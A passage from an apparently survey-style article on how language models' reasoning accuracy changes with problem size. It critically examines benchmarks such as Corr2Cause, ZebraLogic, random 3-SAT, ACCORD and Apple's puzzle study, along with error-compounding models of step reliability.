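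| Test | Yes / no items | Recall, direct | False positives, direct | Recall, with graph | False positives, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, N = 2 to 6 | 180 / 982 | 72% | 2% | 86% | 2% |
| Random, N = 7 | 150 / 150 | 18% | 9% | 87% | 2% |
| ALARM, N = 7 | 150 / 150 | 9% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| ASIA, N = 8 | 20 / 148 | 10% | 14% | 60% | 5% |

On random seven-variable graphs, the direct method found 18% of the true claims, compared with about 72% on the standard test. The 95% interval for the 18% figure is 13% to 25%, so the small sample can't explain the difference. On the ALARM and ASIA items, the model accepted a slightly larger share of false claims than of true ones, so its answers didn't help distinguish true claims from false ones.

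With a written graph, recall on the random graphs was 87%, almost the same as on the standard test. Recall on the eight-variable items was 60%, but that test has only 20 items whose correct answer is yes, and the confidence interval runs from 39% to 78%.

This is the clearest sign of a collapse in the Corr2Cause studies, but it comes from one run of each test. The graphs also differ from those in Corr2Cause, which includes one graph of every possible shape. These are random graphs and parts of medical networks, whose structures may be harder for a model at any size. Testing six-variable graphs from the same families would show how much of the drop comes from the seventh variable.

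The answer is yes for half of the items in the two seven-variable tests, compared with 15% in the standard test. This difference affects F1 and accuracy but not recall or the false-positive rate, unless the researchers got the higher share by including more of the harder kinds of yes item.

Writing out a graph didn't prevent the drop for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the random seven-variable items, its recall was 17% with direct answers and 25% with the graph. The method seems to work only if the model can build a mostly correct graph.

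### From seven to 24 variables

Roy and Parbhoo used an extended dataset with far more variables, from 7 to 24 per problem. They trained RoBERTa-Large, the classifier design that did best in the original Corr2Cause study, on 1.3 million of the new items. They trained a second copy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimization.

Their own method uses a language model without further training. The model proposes candidate graphs and answers simple questions about what would happen if someone changed a variable. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each graph. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the language model GLM-5.1 in the last column.

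| Variables | RoBERTa, ordinary training | RoBERTa, preference training | Roy and Parbhoo's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | 69.7 | 73.0 | 91.4 |
| 11 to 15 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 88.7 |
| 16 to 20 | 45.8 | 52.7 | 84.2 |
| 21 to 24 | 35.1 | 42.9 | 79.8 |

Roy and Parbhoo attribute the trained models' decline to a mathematical limit on how they learn. The labels are a simpler explanation for at least part of the decline.

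The paper states that the correct answer to every test item is no. If so, RoBERTa wrongly accepted about 30% of the claims on the smallest graphs, where its accuracy was 69.7%, and about 65% on the largest, where its accuracy fell to 35.1%.

On a test where every correct answer is "no", a score of 35% shows a strong tendency to answer "yes". Roy and Parbhoo describe scores under 50% as below chance, but this score doesn't show that the model is worse than chance at telling true claims from false ones.

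That tendency needs an explanation, because a model trained only on no items would quickly learn to answer no every time. One possible explanation is in the paper's statistics, where the share of yes items rises from 16% at N = 7 to 46% at N = 18 and above. If these shares describe the training data, the model would have learned that yes is a more common answer on larger graphs.

Suppose a program ignored the premise and answered yes at random, as often as yes occurs in the data at each size. On a test where every correct answer is no, its accuracy would be about 78% for 7 to 10 variables, 65% for 11 to 15, 55% for 16 to 20 and 54% for 21 to 24. RoBERTa's scores are lower, but they fall at nearly the same rate up to 20 variables. In the last group, RoBERTa's accuracy drops from 45.8% to 35.1%, while the guessing program's falls by only about one point.

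If the test set itself has the listed shares of yes items, the statement that all labels are no is wrong. Always answering no would then score 84% at N = 7 and 54% at N = 24. RoBERTa would still do worse than that, but the accuracies would no longer measure only false positives.

The reported F1 scores fit a mixed test set better than one where every correct answer is "no". In an all-"no" set, the F1 for "yes" would be zero or undefined. Precision for "no" would be 100%, so a model with 83.2% accuracy would have an F1 of 90.8% for "no". Averaging that with zero for "yes" would give 45.4%. Roy and Parbhoo report an F1 of 81% to 82% for their best models, which matches none of these figures.

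The premises also seem to differ from those in Corr2Cause. At N = 7 they average 112 tokens, about a quarter of the length of Corr2Cause's premises at N = 6. At N = 24 they average 1,149 tokens, or about four per pair of variables, which is roughly the length of "A correlates with B". This leaves little room for the conditional independencies that a solver needs to work out the graph. The extended results therefore can't be treated as a simple continuation of the curve from two to six variables.

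### Low scores without instructions

Roy and Parbhoo also tested language models on the original Corr2Cause without their method or worked examples, and the scores were surprisingly low. The table compares two of these models with three from the other studies, all of which answered a single prompt.

| Model | PC instructions | F1 (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | no | 30.1 | 33.4 |
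| GLM-5.1 | no | 34.2 | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (685B) | yes | 64.6 | 86.0 |
| o3-mini | yes | 66.3 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | yes | 77.5 | 93.6 |

Qwen3.5-122B scored far below the smaller Qwen3.5-27B. If its F1 refers to yes answers, it accepted about 77% of false claims, compared with about 2% for the smaller model. Roy and Parbhoo take the low scores as confirmation that a model can't solve the task through raw ability alone. The results for o3-mini and Qwen3.5-27B contradict this, since neither had further training on Corr2Cause or help from an outside solver.

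The instructions probably explain some of the gap. When Sun and colleagues removed them from the graph method, Qwen3.5-27B's F1 fell to 36.2%, close to GLM-5.1's score. But its accuracy was still 87.3%, because it mostly missed true claims rather than accepting false ones. A lack of instructions therefore doesn't fully explain why the other models answered yes so often.

The scores also mix different measures. Roy and Parbhoo describe their F1 as an average over the six hypothesis forms. They list GPT-4's 29.1% under the same heading, but it is the F1 for yes answers over the whole test, calculated from a precision of 20.92% and a recall of 47.66%. They also report the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B with their method as 93.9% in one table and 88.3% in another, with the same F1 in both.

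Finally, it is unclear which items Roy and Parbhoo used. They give the size of the Corr2Cause test set as 7,524, but the current version has 1,162 items and the first had 2,246. In the statistics that Jin and colleagues published, 7,524 is the number of five-variable training items, so the figure may be a copying error. If Roy and Parbhoo did test on those items, their scores on the original benchmark cover only five-variable problems and are not comparable with results from the standard test set.

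## Other ways to measure how large a problem is

On Corr2Cause, text length and the number of possible graphs and checks all grow with N, so an accuracy curve can't show which of them makes the items harder. Other reasoning tests measure size in at least five further ways:

- Text length is the number of words or tokens in the problem.
- The number of possible states is how many combinations of values the variables could take before the solver uses any clue.
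- Inference depth is the number of steps, or hops, between the given facts and the answer.
- Tightness is the number of conditions per variable.
- Search work is how often a conventional solver program runs into a contradiction and has to go back.

Some tests hold one of these fixed, at least roughly, while another varies.

### How variables multiply states

The number of possible states in a problem depends on how many values each variable can take, as well as on the number of variables, N. If each variable can take k values, there are k^N states. Ten yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and ten variables with three values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049. When the variables have different numbers of values, the total is the product of those numbers. Two variables with three and four values therefore have 12 states, the same number as three variables with two, two and three values.

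Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, measured difficulty by the number of states. In one task, the prompt lists how often each combination of values occurred in a sample, and the model must name the most frequent one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over 100 prompts for each number of states.

| Model | 12 states | 27 states | 36 states | 54 states |
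|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 57 | 35 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 | 83 | 81 | 65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 98 | 98 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

The task only requires finding the largest number in a list, yet the small models got much worse as the list grew. Each extra state also adds a line to the prompt, so the drop could come from the number of states, the length of the text, or both.

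A second experiment comes closer to separating them. Pournemat and colleagues replaced the counts with the raw observations, five per state on average, so the models had to do the counting. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini, which were almost perfect with the counts, lost accuracy steadily as the number of states rose. The researchers then kept the number of states at 12 and added observations but no new variables, and accuracy still fell. When GPT-4.1 mini could write and run code to count the observations, it nearly matched its scores with ready-made counts.

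### Logic grids with the same number of variables

A logic grid puzzle describes a row of houses whose occupants differ in name, drink, hobby and so on. The solver has to find the only complete arrangement that fits clues such as "the person who likes milk is Eric". Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 such puzzles for *ZebraLogic*, 40 for each combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes.

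With h houses, the values of one attribute can be ordered in h! = h × (h − 1) × … × 1 ways, so a puzzle with a attributes has (h!)^a possible states. Each cell of the grid is a variable, so the number of variables is h × a. Four of the grid sizes have 12 variables but very different numbers of states.

| Houses | Attributes | Variables | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 2⁶ = 64 |
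| 3 | 4 | 12 | 6⁴ = 1,296 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 24³ = 13,824 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 720² = 518,400 |

Lin and colleagues grouped the puzzles by number of states. The table gives the percentage that each model solved.

| Model | Under 1,000 (320 puzzles) | 1,000 to 1 million (280) | 1 million to 10 billion (200) | Over 10 billion (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
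| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and o1's scores are the best of three runs. The two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, kept most of their accuracy up to a million states, while the others had lost most of theirs by then. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as the 8B version, but its advantage almost disappeared above a million states.

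The groups also differ in the number of variables. Grids in the first group have 4 to 12 cells and those in the last have 24 to 36. A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right, so the marking gets stricter as the grid grows.

The number of states also determines how often guessing succeeds. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each puzzle 128 times and counted a puzzle as solved if any answer was right. This raised its score from 80.0% to 99.7% in the first group and from 19.6% to 92.9% in the second. A program that guessed at random 128 times would solve about 81% of the first group but only about 2% of the second. The result for the first group therefore provides little evidence about reasoning, but the result for the second shows that GPT-4o could often reach the right arrangement, though unreliably. In the two larger groups, it got the right answer at least once for 49% and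 7% of puzzles.

### Search work

The number of states does not depend on the clues. A puzzle with six houses and six attributes has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ states, but if the clues directly state what is in each house, the solver only has to copy them out. A smaller puzzle with indirect clues can take more work.

Lin and colleagues measured this work with Z3, a conventional solver. Z3 tries values and follows their consequences. When they contradict a clue, it records a conflict and backs up. The researchers ran it 32 times on each puzzle and averaged the conflicts. Puzzles with no conflicts usually need only a chain of direct deductions. Most of the language models struggled once a puzzle had more than about 20 conflicts or 10 million states.

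The models' reasoning also grew longer as the number of conflicts increased. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview, an early version of o1, used about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, the amount of reasoning stopped growing.

Conflict counts depend on the solver. Another solver might try values in a different order and record a different number of conflicts, and a language model doesn't have to work the way Z3 does. Lin and colleagues also plotted accuracy against conflicts and against states separately, so their plots don't show how much conflicts matter among puzzles with the same number of states.

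### Satisfiability and the ratio of clauses to variables

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition on a list. Each condition, called a clause, joins variables with "or", and any variable can have a "not" in front. In 3-SAT, every clause contains three variables. With only three variables, x, y and z, there are eight assignments and eight possible clauses, and each clause rules out exactly one assignment.

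| Clause | Assignment it rules out (x, y, z) |
|---|---|
| x or y or z | false, false, false |
| x or y or not z | false, false, true |
| x or not y or z | false, true, false |
| x or not y or not z | false, true, true |
| not x or y or z | true, false, false |
| not x or y or not z | true, false, true |
| not x or not y or z | true, true, false |
| not x or not y or not z | true, true, true |

The first seven clauses form a satisfiable formula, because setting all three variables to true satisfies every clause. Adding the eighth makes it unsatisfiable. Both formulas have the same number of variables and states, and only the ratio of clauses to variables has changed, from 7/3 to 8/3.

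With more variables, each clause still rules out an eighth of all assignments, but different clauses often rule out the same ones. A random formula with N variables and L clauses has an average of 2^N × (7/8)^L satisfying assignments. For 75 variables, this is more than 20 million at a ratio L/N of 3.5 and about 0.05 at a ratio of 5.5. Nearly all random formulas with a low ratio are therefore satisfiable, and nearly all with a high ratio are not. In large formulas, this change is abrupt. It occurs at a ratio of about 4.26 and is called a phase transition. Conventional solvers search the most near this ratio. They search less at lower ratios, where solutions are plentiful, and at higher ones, where contradictions appear early.

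This makes 3-SAT useful for testing whether difficulty depends on tightness when N stays fixed. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) and *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) study language models at this transition. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) generated 320 random formulas with 75 variables at each of five ratios, from 3.5 to 5.5, and used the solver MiniSat to find the correct answers.

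Most of the language models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the ratio, so their accuracy was close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5 and close to zero at 5.0 and above. A program that always answered "satisfiable" would show the same apparent collapse. If the models had struggled with the same formulas as a conventional solver, their accuracy would have dipped near 4.26 and recovered at 5.5. Only GPT-5 followed the true pattern at all, answering "satisfiable" less often as the ratio rose, though its answers changed later and more slowly than the actual share of satisfiable formulas.

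### Changing N with the ratio nearly fixed

In a second experiment, Zhang, Chen and Chen kept the ratio between 3.5 and 4.0 and varied N. They used 70 unsatisfiable formulas at each of 13 sizes, from 5 variables to 140. Accuracy fell as N rose, with sharp drops from 25 variables onward. Reasoning models such as GPT-5, o1 and o3-mini did better than the others, but their accuracy also fell. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku got almost everything wrong on the larger formulas.

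A set of only unsatisfiable formulas can't show whether a model can tell them from satisfiable ones. The Corr2Cause groups in which every correct answer is "no" have the same limitation. Accuracy could have fallen as the formulas got longer because the models found fewer contradictions, or because they became more inclined to answer "satisfiable".

The selection also makes the formulas unusual. Most random formulas with a ratio below 4.26 are satisfiable, and unsatisfiable ones become rarer as N grows. The largest selected formulas probably came mostly from the upper end of the range of ratios, so the ratio may have risen slightly with N. The number of clauses rose from about 20 at N = 5 to around 500 at N = 140, so the text grew longer as the number of variables increased.

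### Matched pairs

The third experiment added the missing satisfiable formulas. For each unsatisfiable formula, Zhang, Chen and Chen made a satisfiable partner by changing a single clause. They reversed a "not", swapped one variable for another or deleted the clause, and checked the result with MiniSat. Deleting any clause from the eight-clause formula above would make it satisfiable.

The two formulas in a pair have the same number of variables, almost the same length and ratios that differ by at most 1/N. A model can't use these features to tell them apart and has to work out the effect of the changed clause. Pairing also makes each answer correct for exactly half of the formulas at every size.

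The researchers measured the percentage of pairs in which a model got both formulas right. A model that always gives the same answer has an accuracy of 50% but a pair score of zero. A model that guesses at random each time gets both right in 25% of pairs.

With 25 or more variables, most of the non-reasoning models had pair scores below 20% and accuracies around 50%. Those pair scores are lower than random guessing would give, which may be because the models often gave the same answer to both formulas in a pair. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right at 25 variables. At 50 variables it got 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit. If that left 14 of the 70 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for this score would be about 16% to 61%.

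Pairing removes the differences between the two formulas in a pair, but larger formulas are still longer, so the decline with N may partly come from length. The satisfiable formulas are also unlikely to be typical. The researchers make each one by deleting a clause from an unsatisfiable formula, so all of its solutions must violate the deleted clause. Such a formula probably has fewer solutions than a random satisfiable formula of the same size, and may be harder to solve.

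Zhang, Chen and Chen then repeated the paired test with two variables per clause instead of three. This problem, 2-SAT, can be solved in time proportional to the formula's length, while 3-SAT generally takes search. GPT-5 still did well on 2-SAT at 50 variables, the size at which most of its 3-SAT runs timed out. Both problems have 2⁵⁰ possible states at that size, so neither N nor the number of states explains the difference. Text length may explain some of it, because random 2-SAT formulas become unsatisfiable at about one clause per variable and so can be much shorter.

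A problem's size can also change when it is rewritten in another form. The researchers converted the 3-SAT formulas into vertex cover problems, where the task is to decide whether a limited number of points in a network can touch every connection. The answer stays the same, but the standard conversion creates two points for each variable and three for each clause, so a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses becomes a network of 350 points. GPT-5's pair score at 25 variables was 79% on the formulas and about 27% on the networks.

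Across all models, the answer for a formula matched the answer for its network 75.3% of the time. Zhang, Chen and Chen take this as a sign that models apply stable rules to different forms of a problem. However, a model that always answered "satisfiable" would match every time, and many of the models gave that answer nearly always.

### Reasoning steps and distractors

Two texts of the same length can require different numbers of reasoning steps. *ACCORD* (Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues, 2024) controls both the number of steps and the number of irrelevant statements in commonsense questions. One question asks where someone leaving the planet ends up first. The model must suppose that outer space is part of a watch and that the watch appears near the planet. Linking "outer space" to the planet takes two steps, one for each statement. Statements outside such a chain are distractors, and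 a question has at most five steps and distractors combined.

GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B did worse as the number of hops increased. But when the researchers pooled all the items, accuracy rose with the number of distractors, which made irrelevant statements appear to help.

The limit of five explains this result, because an item with no distractors can have up to five hops, but an item with four distractors can have only one. The last column of the table shows the effect with invented scores. In these scores, accuracy is 90% with one hop and no distractors, and it falls by 15 points for each additional hop and 2 points for each distractor.

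| Distractors | Possible hops | Average hops | Pooled accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 65.5% |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 76.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 82% |

Pooled accuracy rises by 22 points even though every distractor makes an item harder. Roewer-Després and colleagues found the same reversal in their real results, where the number of hops affected accuracy much more than the total number of statements. Distractors slightly lowered accuracy among items with the same number of hops, but when the total number of statements was the same, the models did better on items with more distractors.

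The content of a problem also affected accuracy, and none of the size measures would reflect this. With the same number of hops and distractors, the models did much worse when the statements supported an answer that contradicts common sense.

### Combining several measures into one score

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, combined several features of a logic problem into a single score, the Logical Complexity Metric (LoCM). After translating a problem into formal logic, they add up its logical operators, with these weights:

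- 1 for "and" and "or"
- 2 for "not", "all" and "some"
- 3 for "if … then" and "if and only if"
- 3.5 for "either … or, but not both"

They then add 2 for every hop and take the square root of the total. In the earlier RuleTaker example, showing that Bob is green takes two rules and two hops. In formal logic, each rule contains one "all" and one "if … then", which together add 5. The two rules add 10 and the two hops add 4, so the total is 14 and the LoCM is about 3.7.

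More complex problems usually have more premises, so LoCM could just be measuring the number of premises. To check, the researchers compared problems within two narrow ranges of premise count. In each problem, the model must judge whether a claim is true, false or uncertain, so random guessing would score about 33%.

| LoCM, 1 to 5 premises | Accuracy | LoCM, 14 to 17 premises | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
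| 1.4 to 2.4 | 96.77% | 5.1 to 6.3 | 77.78% |
| 2.4 to 3.4 | 95.30% | 6.3 to 7.4 | 66.67% |
| 3.4 to 4.4 | 93.08% | 7.4 to 8.5 | 61.67% |
| 4.4 to 5.4 | 85.39% | 8.5 to 9.7 | 49.57% |

Among problems with 14 to 17 premises, accuracy fell by 28 points from the lowest LoCM range to the highest. The number of premises can't account for much of this, because it barely changed. Text length still might account for it, since a premise with more operators is usually a longer sentence.

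Zhang, Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of problems behind each percentage. A score of 77.78% could come from 7 right answers out of 9, which would give a 95% interval from 45% to 94%. The steady fall across all four ranges is less likely to be due to chance, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

The way the weights were chosen also made a decline in accuracy more likely to appear. The researchers tried different weights on a separate set of problems and kept the ones for which LoCM correlated most strongly with accuracy. Even so, the full score's correlation with accuracy was only slightly stronger than that of the number of hops alone (−0.391 before taking the square root, compared with −0.370). The features tend to increase together, so any one of them carries much of the same information as the others.

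### Causal claims in real texts

In all these tests, a program writes the problem and the text contains everything needed to solve it. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 292 published papers that each contain a diagram of causes and effects. The researchers removed the diagram from each paper, told the model how many variables the diagram had, and asked the model to reconstruct it from the text. The diagrams have between 5 and 140 variables, and 90% of them contain feedback loops, which the causal graphs in Corr2Cause do not allow.

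The number of nodes was only weakly correlated with F1 (−0.13) and accounted for less than 2% of the variation between papers. The correlation for the number of arrows was −0.18. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average F1 of 53.5% and scored practically the same on the quarter of papers with the most nodes as on the quarter with the fewest. For Qwen2.5 32B, an older and weaker model, the difference between those quarters was 12 points.

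The scoring is probably one reason for the weak relationship. A model gets credit for each part of the diagram it recovers, whereas a logic grid with one wrong cell counts as a failure. A model that recovers half of every diagram would therefore get a similar F1 on small and large ones. Many of the arrows can also be found independently of each other, so a larger diagram doesn't necessarily require a longer chain of reasoning.

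Explicitness had a much larger effect. Saklad and colleagues define it as the fraction of nodes that the text mentions, directly or indirectly. F1 was about half as high for the least explicit papers as for the most explicit ones. Longer papers tended to mention more of the nodes, and text length had almost no effect on the scores of most models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 8 points higher on the longest quarter of papers than on the shortest quarter.

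Part of the effect of explicitness comes from the scoring, because a model can only guess at a variable that the text never mentions. To test whether finding the variables was the main difficulty, the researchers gave the models the correct names. Claude Opus 4.5's F1 rose only from 53.5% to 55.1%, and they concluded that the main problem was causal reasoning. But the 53.5% score includes the nodes and gives partial credit, while the 55.1% score covers only arrows and requires exact matches. Without the names, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 29.7% on a stricter count of matching arrows. That count relied on an AI judge to match differently worded names, so it isn't exactly comparable with 55.1%, but the gap suggests that identifying the variables was a large part of the difficulty.

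## Why accuracy can fall suddenly

A model that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most large problems, because longer solutions give it more chances to go wrong. Suppose a solution has s steps, the model gets each step right with probability p (its step reliability), and a single error ruins the answer. The model then solves the whole problem with probability p^s.

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and N disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves. The table compares this count with that of a task that takes one step for each pair of N variables, such as checking every pair in a causal graph for a connection.

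| N | Hanoi moves | Success if p = 0.999 | Pairs of variables | Success if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 99% | 6 | 94% |
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 15 | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 28 | 75% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 45 | 64% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66 | 52% |

In both tasks, the error rate per step stays constant as the problem grows. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi nevertheless collapses, while accuracy on pair checking falls gently, even though pair checking has ten times as many errors per step. To move a stack with one more disk, the solver moves the smaller stack aside, moves the largest disk, and moves the smaller stack back on top. Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the number of moves and squares the probability of success, which falls from 77% at 8 disks to 60% at 9, 36% at 10, 13% at 11 and 2% at 12. Squaring hardly changes a probability near 100%, so accuracy falls very little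 at first.

The shape also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. The same scores form a smooth curve that is steepest at the start when they are plotted against the number of moves instead of the number of disks.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind CLUTRR, solve the formula for task length. A model completes half its attempts at a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps for p = 0.99, 693 for p = 0.999 and 6,931 for p = 0.9999. A small gain in step reliability can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model can do. The same gains look modest on the Tower of Hanoi, where the largest puzzle the model solves at least half the time goes from 6 disks to 9 and then 12.

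### Whether errors are constant and independent

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from an error. Real models break all three assumptions to some extent.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined how errors spread through written working. They had GPT-3 and GPT-4 attempt multiplications, logic grid puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, and compared each intermediate value with the correct one. They distinguished three kinds of error, which 7 × 49 can illustrate. The first step is 7 × 9 = 63, so the solver writes 3 and carries 6.

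- A local error is a wrong step from correct inputs, such as carrying 5 instead of 6.
- A propagation error is a correct step from a wrong input. With the wrong carry, 28 + 5 = 33 is correct addition but gives the wrong value.
- A restoration error is a wrong step that produces the right value, such as 28 + 5 = 34.

Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models could do single steps but not combine them into a correct solution. But occasional slips would produce the same pattern, because one early local error can make many later values wrong.

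The models sometimes reached the correct answer despite errors in their working. When they multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3% of their correct final answers came with at least one such error. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized many of these products.

They also derived a bound that allows for recovery. Let ε be the probability of an error at each step, and let c be the probability that a step brings a wrong solution back to the right value. If A(t) is the probability of being right after t steps, then:

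A(t) = (1 − ε) × A(t − 1) + c × (1 − A(t − 1))

Over many steps, accuracy A(t) approaches c/(c + ε). With ε = 0.001 and no recovery (c = 0), accuracy after 4,095 steps is 2%, as in the table. If c is also 0.001, accuracy levels off at 50%. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong input should lead to the right output only by chance. This assumption is less plausible for a reasoning model, which can check and correct a draft before it answers.

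Sinha and colleagues tested whether models stay equally reliable from step to step. They gave them a dictionary of common words, each assigned a number. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out any working. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs.

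Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, so an old error did not count again. Accuracy per turn still fell. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text affected their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But accuracy fell for all these models as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

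Self-conditioning can't explain a fall in a score that requires every step to be right, because it begins only after the first error, when the attempt has already failed. It does affect scores that give partial credit and a model's chance of recovery. Longer text, however, can make the first error more likely.

Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not show self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In other models, deleting the earlier turns reduced the effect, while telling them to check their answers did not fully remove it.

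Models could also complete longer tasks in one turn when they wrote out their working. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these lengths would imply about one error in every 9,800 steps for GPT-5, 1,900 for Claude and 540 for Gemini.

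### Apple's puzzle study

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size a program can set. It reported that the models' accuracy fell to zero on large puzzles.

| Puzzle | Task | N | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg | Disks | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of checkers across one empty space | Checkers of each color | (N + 1)² − 1 |
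| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river | Actor–agent pairs | Roughly proportional to N |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Blocks | Roughly proportional to N |

In River Crossing, an actor may not be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. The boat holds two people when there are up to three pairs, and three people when there are more.

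The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the standard DeepSeek-V3. It also included o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator ran the moves one by one and accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, even if it was not the shortest.

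Shojaee and colleagues describe three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, standard models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, reasoning models did better. On large ones, both scored zero. Reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at about 8 or 9 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, but at only three pairs in River Crossing, where the solution takes 11 moves.

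A model that fails all 25 attempts could still have a true accuracy as high as 13%, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval. Compounding errors could account for some of these zeros. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with 8 disks, and its accuracy collapsed at 9. Squaring 18.2% gives a predicted accuracy of about 3% at 9 disks, and a model with that accuracy would fail all 25 attempts about 43% of the time.

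**Other results don't fit a constant error rate per move.** If the rate were constant, the first error would tend to come at about the same move whatever the number of disks. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got past move 100 with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12. It also solved almost every five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. With a constant error rate and a typical first error at move 100, it would have solved only about 80% of them. Claude's reliability therefore seems to have depended on the size of the puzzle as well as the number of moves it had already made.

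Where a model first went wrong also depended on the puzzle. In River Crossing with three pairs, Claude typically made its first error at move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training data contained fewer examples of River Crossing. They therefore advise against using the number of moves to compare the difficulty of different puzzles.

Reasoning models wrote out more working as puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they unexpectedly began to write less, even though most were far below the token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Compounding errors alone would not explain this, because a model still working through every step would write more for a larger puzzle. The models must have changed their approach, perhaps by stopping early or taking a shortcut.

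Shojaee and colleagues also checked the candidate solutions in Claude's written reasoning. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, correct solutions mostly came late. On the hardest puzzles, Claude found no correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong one.

In another experiment, the researchers included an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt. Accuracy in the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They see this as a limit on the models' ability to follow logical steps. Sinha and colleagues largely agree that the models fail at following the steps, but don't regard this as a failure of reasoning. In their view, the models already know the plan, since they follow it correctly for many moves before making a mistake. Knowing the algorithm would not make each move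 more reliable.

The Checker Jumping result is harder to interpret because the algorithm in that prompt still requires the model to search. The model has to try possible moves and back up when they lead nowhere, which can take many more steps than the solution.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the chatbot Claude Opus, argues that the design of the Apple study caused much of the collapse. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) notes that the comment began as a joke but considers some of its objections legitimate.

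The first objection concerns the length of the answer. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the move list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could have written out a solution for 13 or more disks. But accuracy collapsed at about 8 or 9 disks, when the solution takes up less than a tenth of the limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short. In one replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

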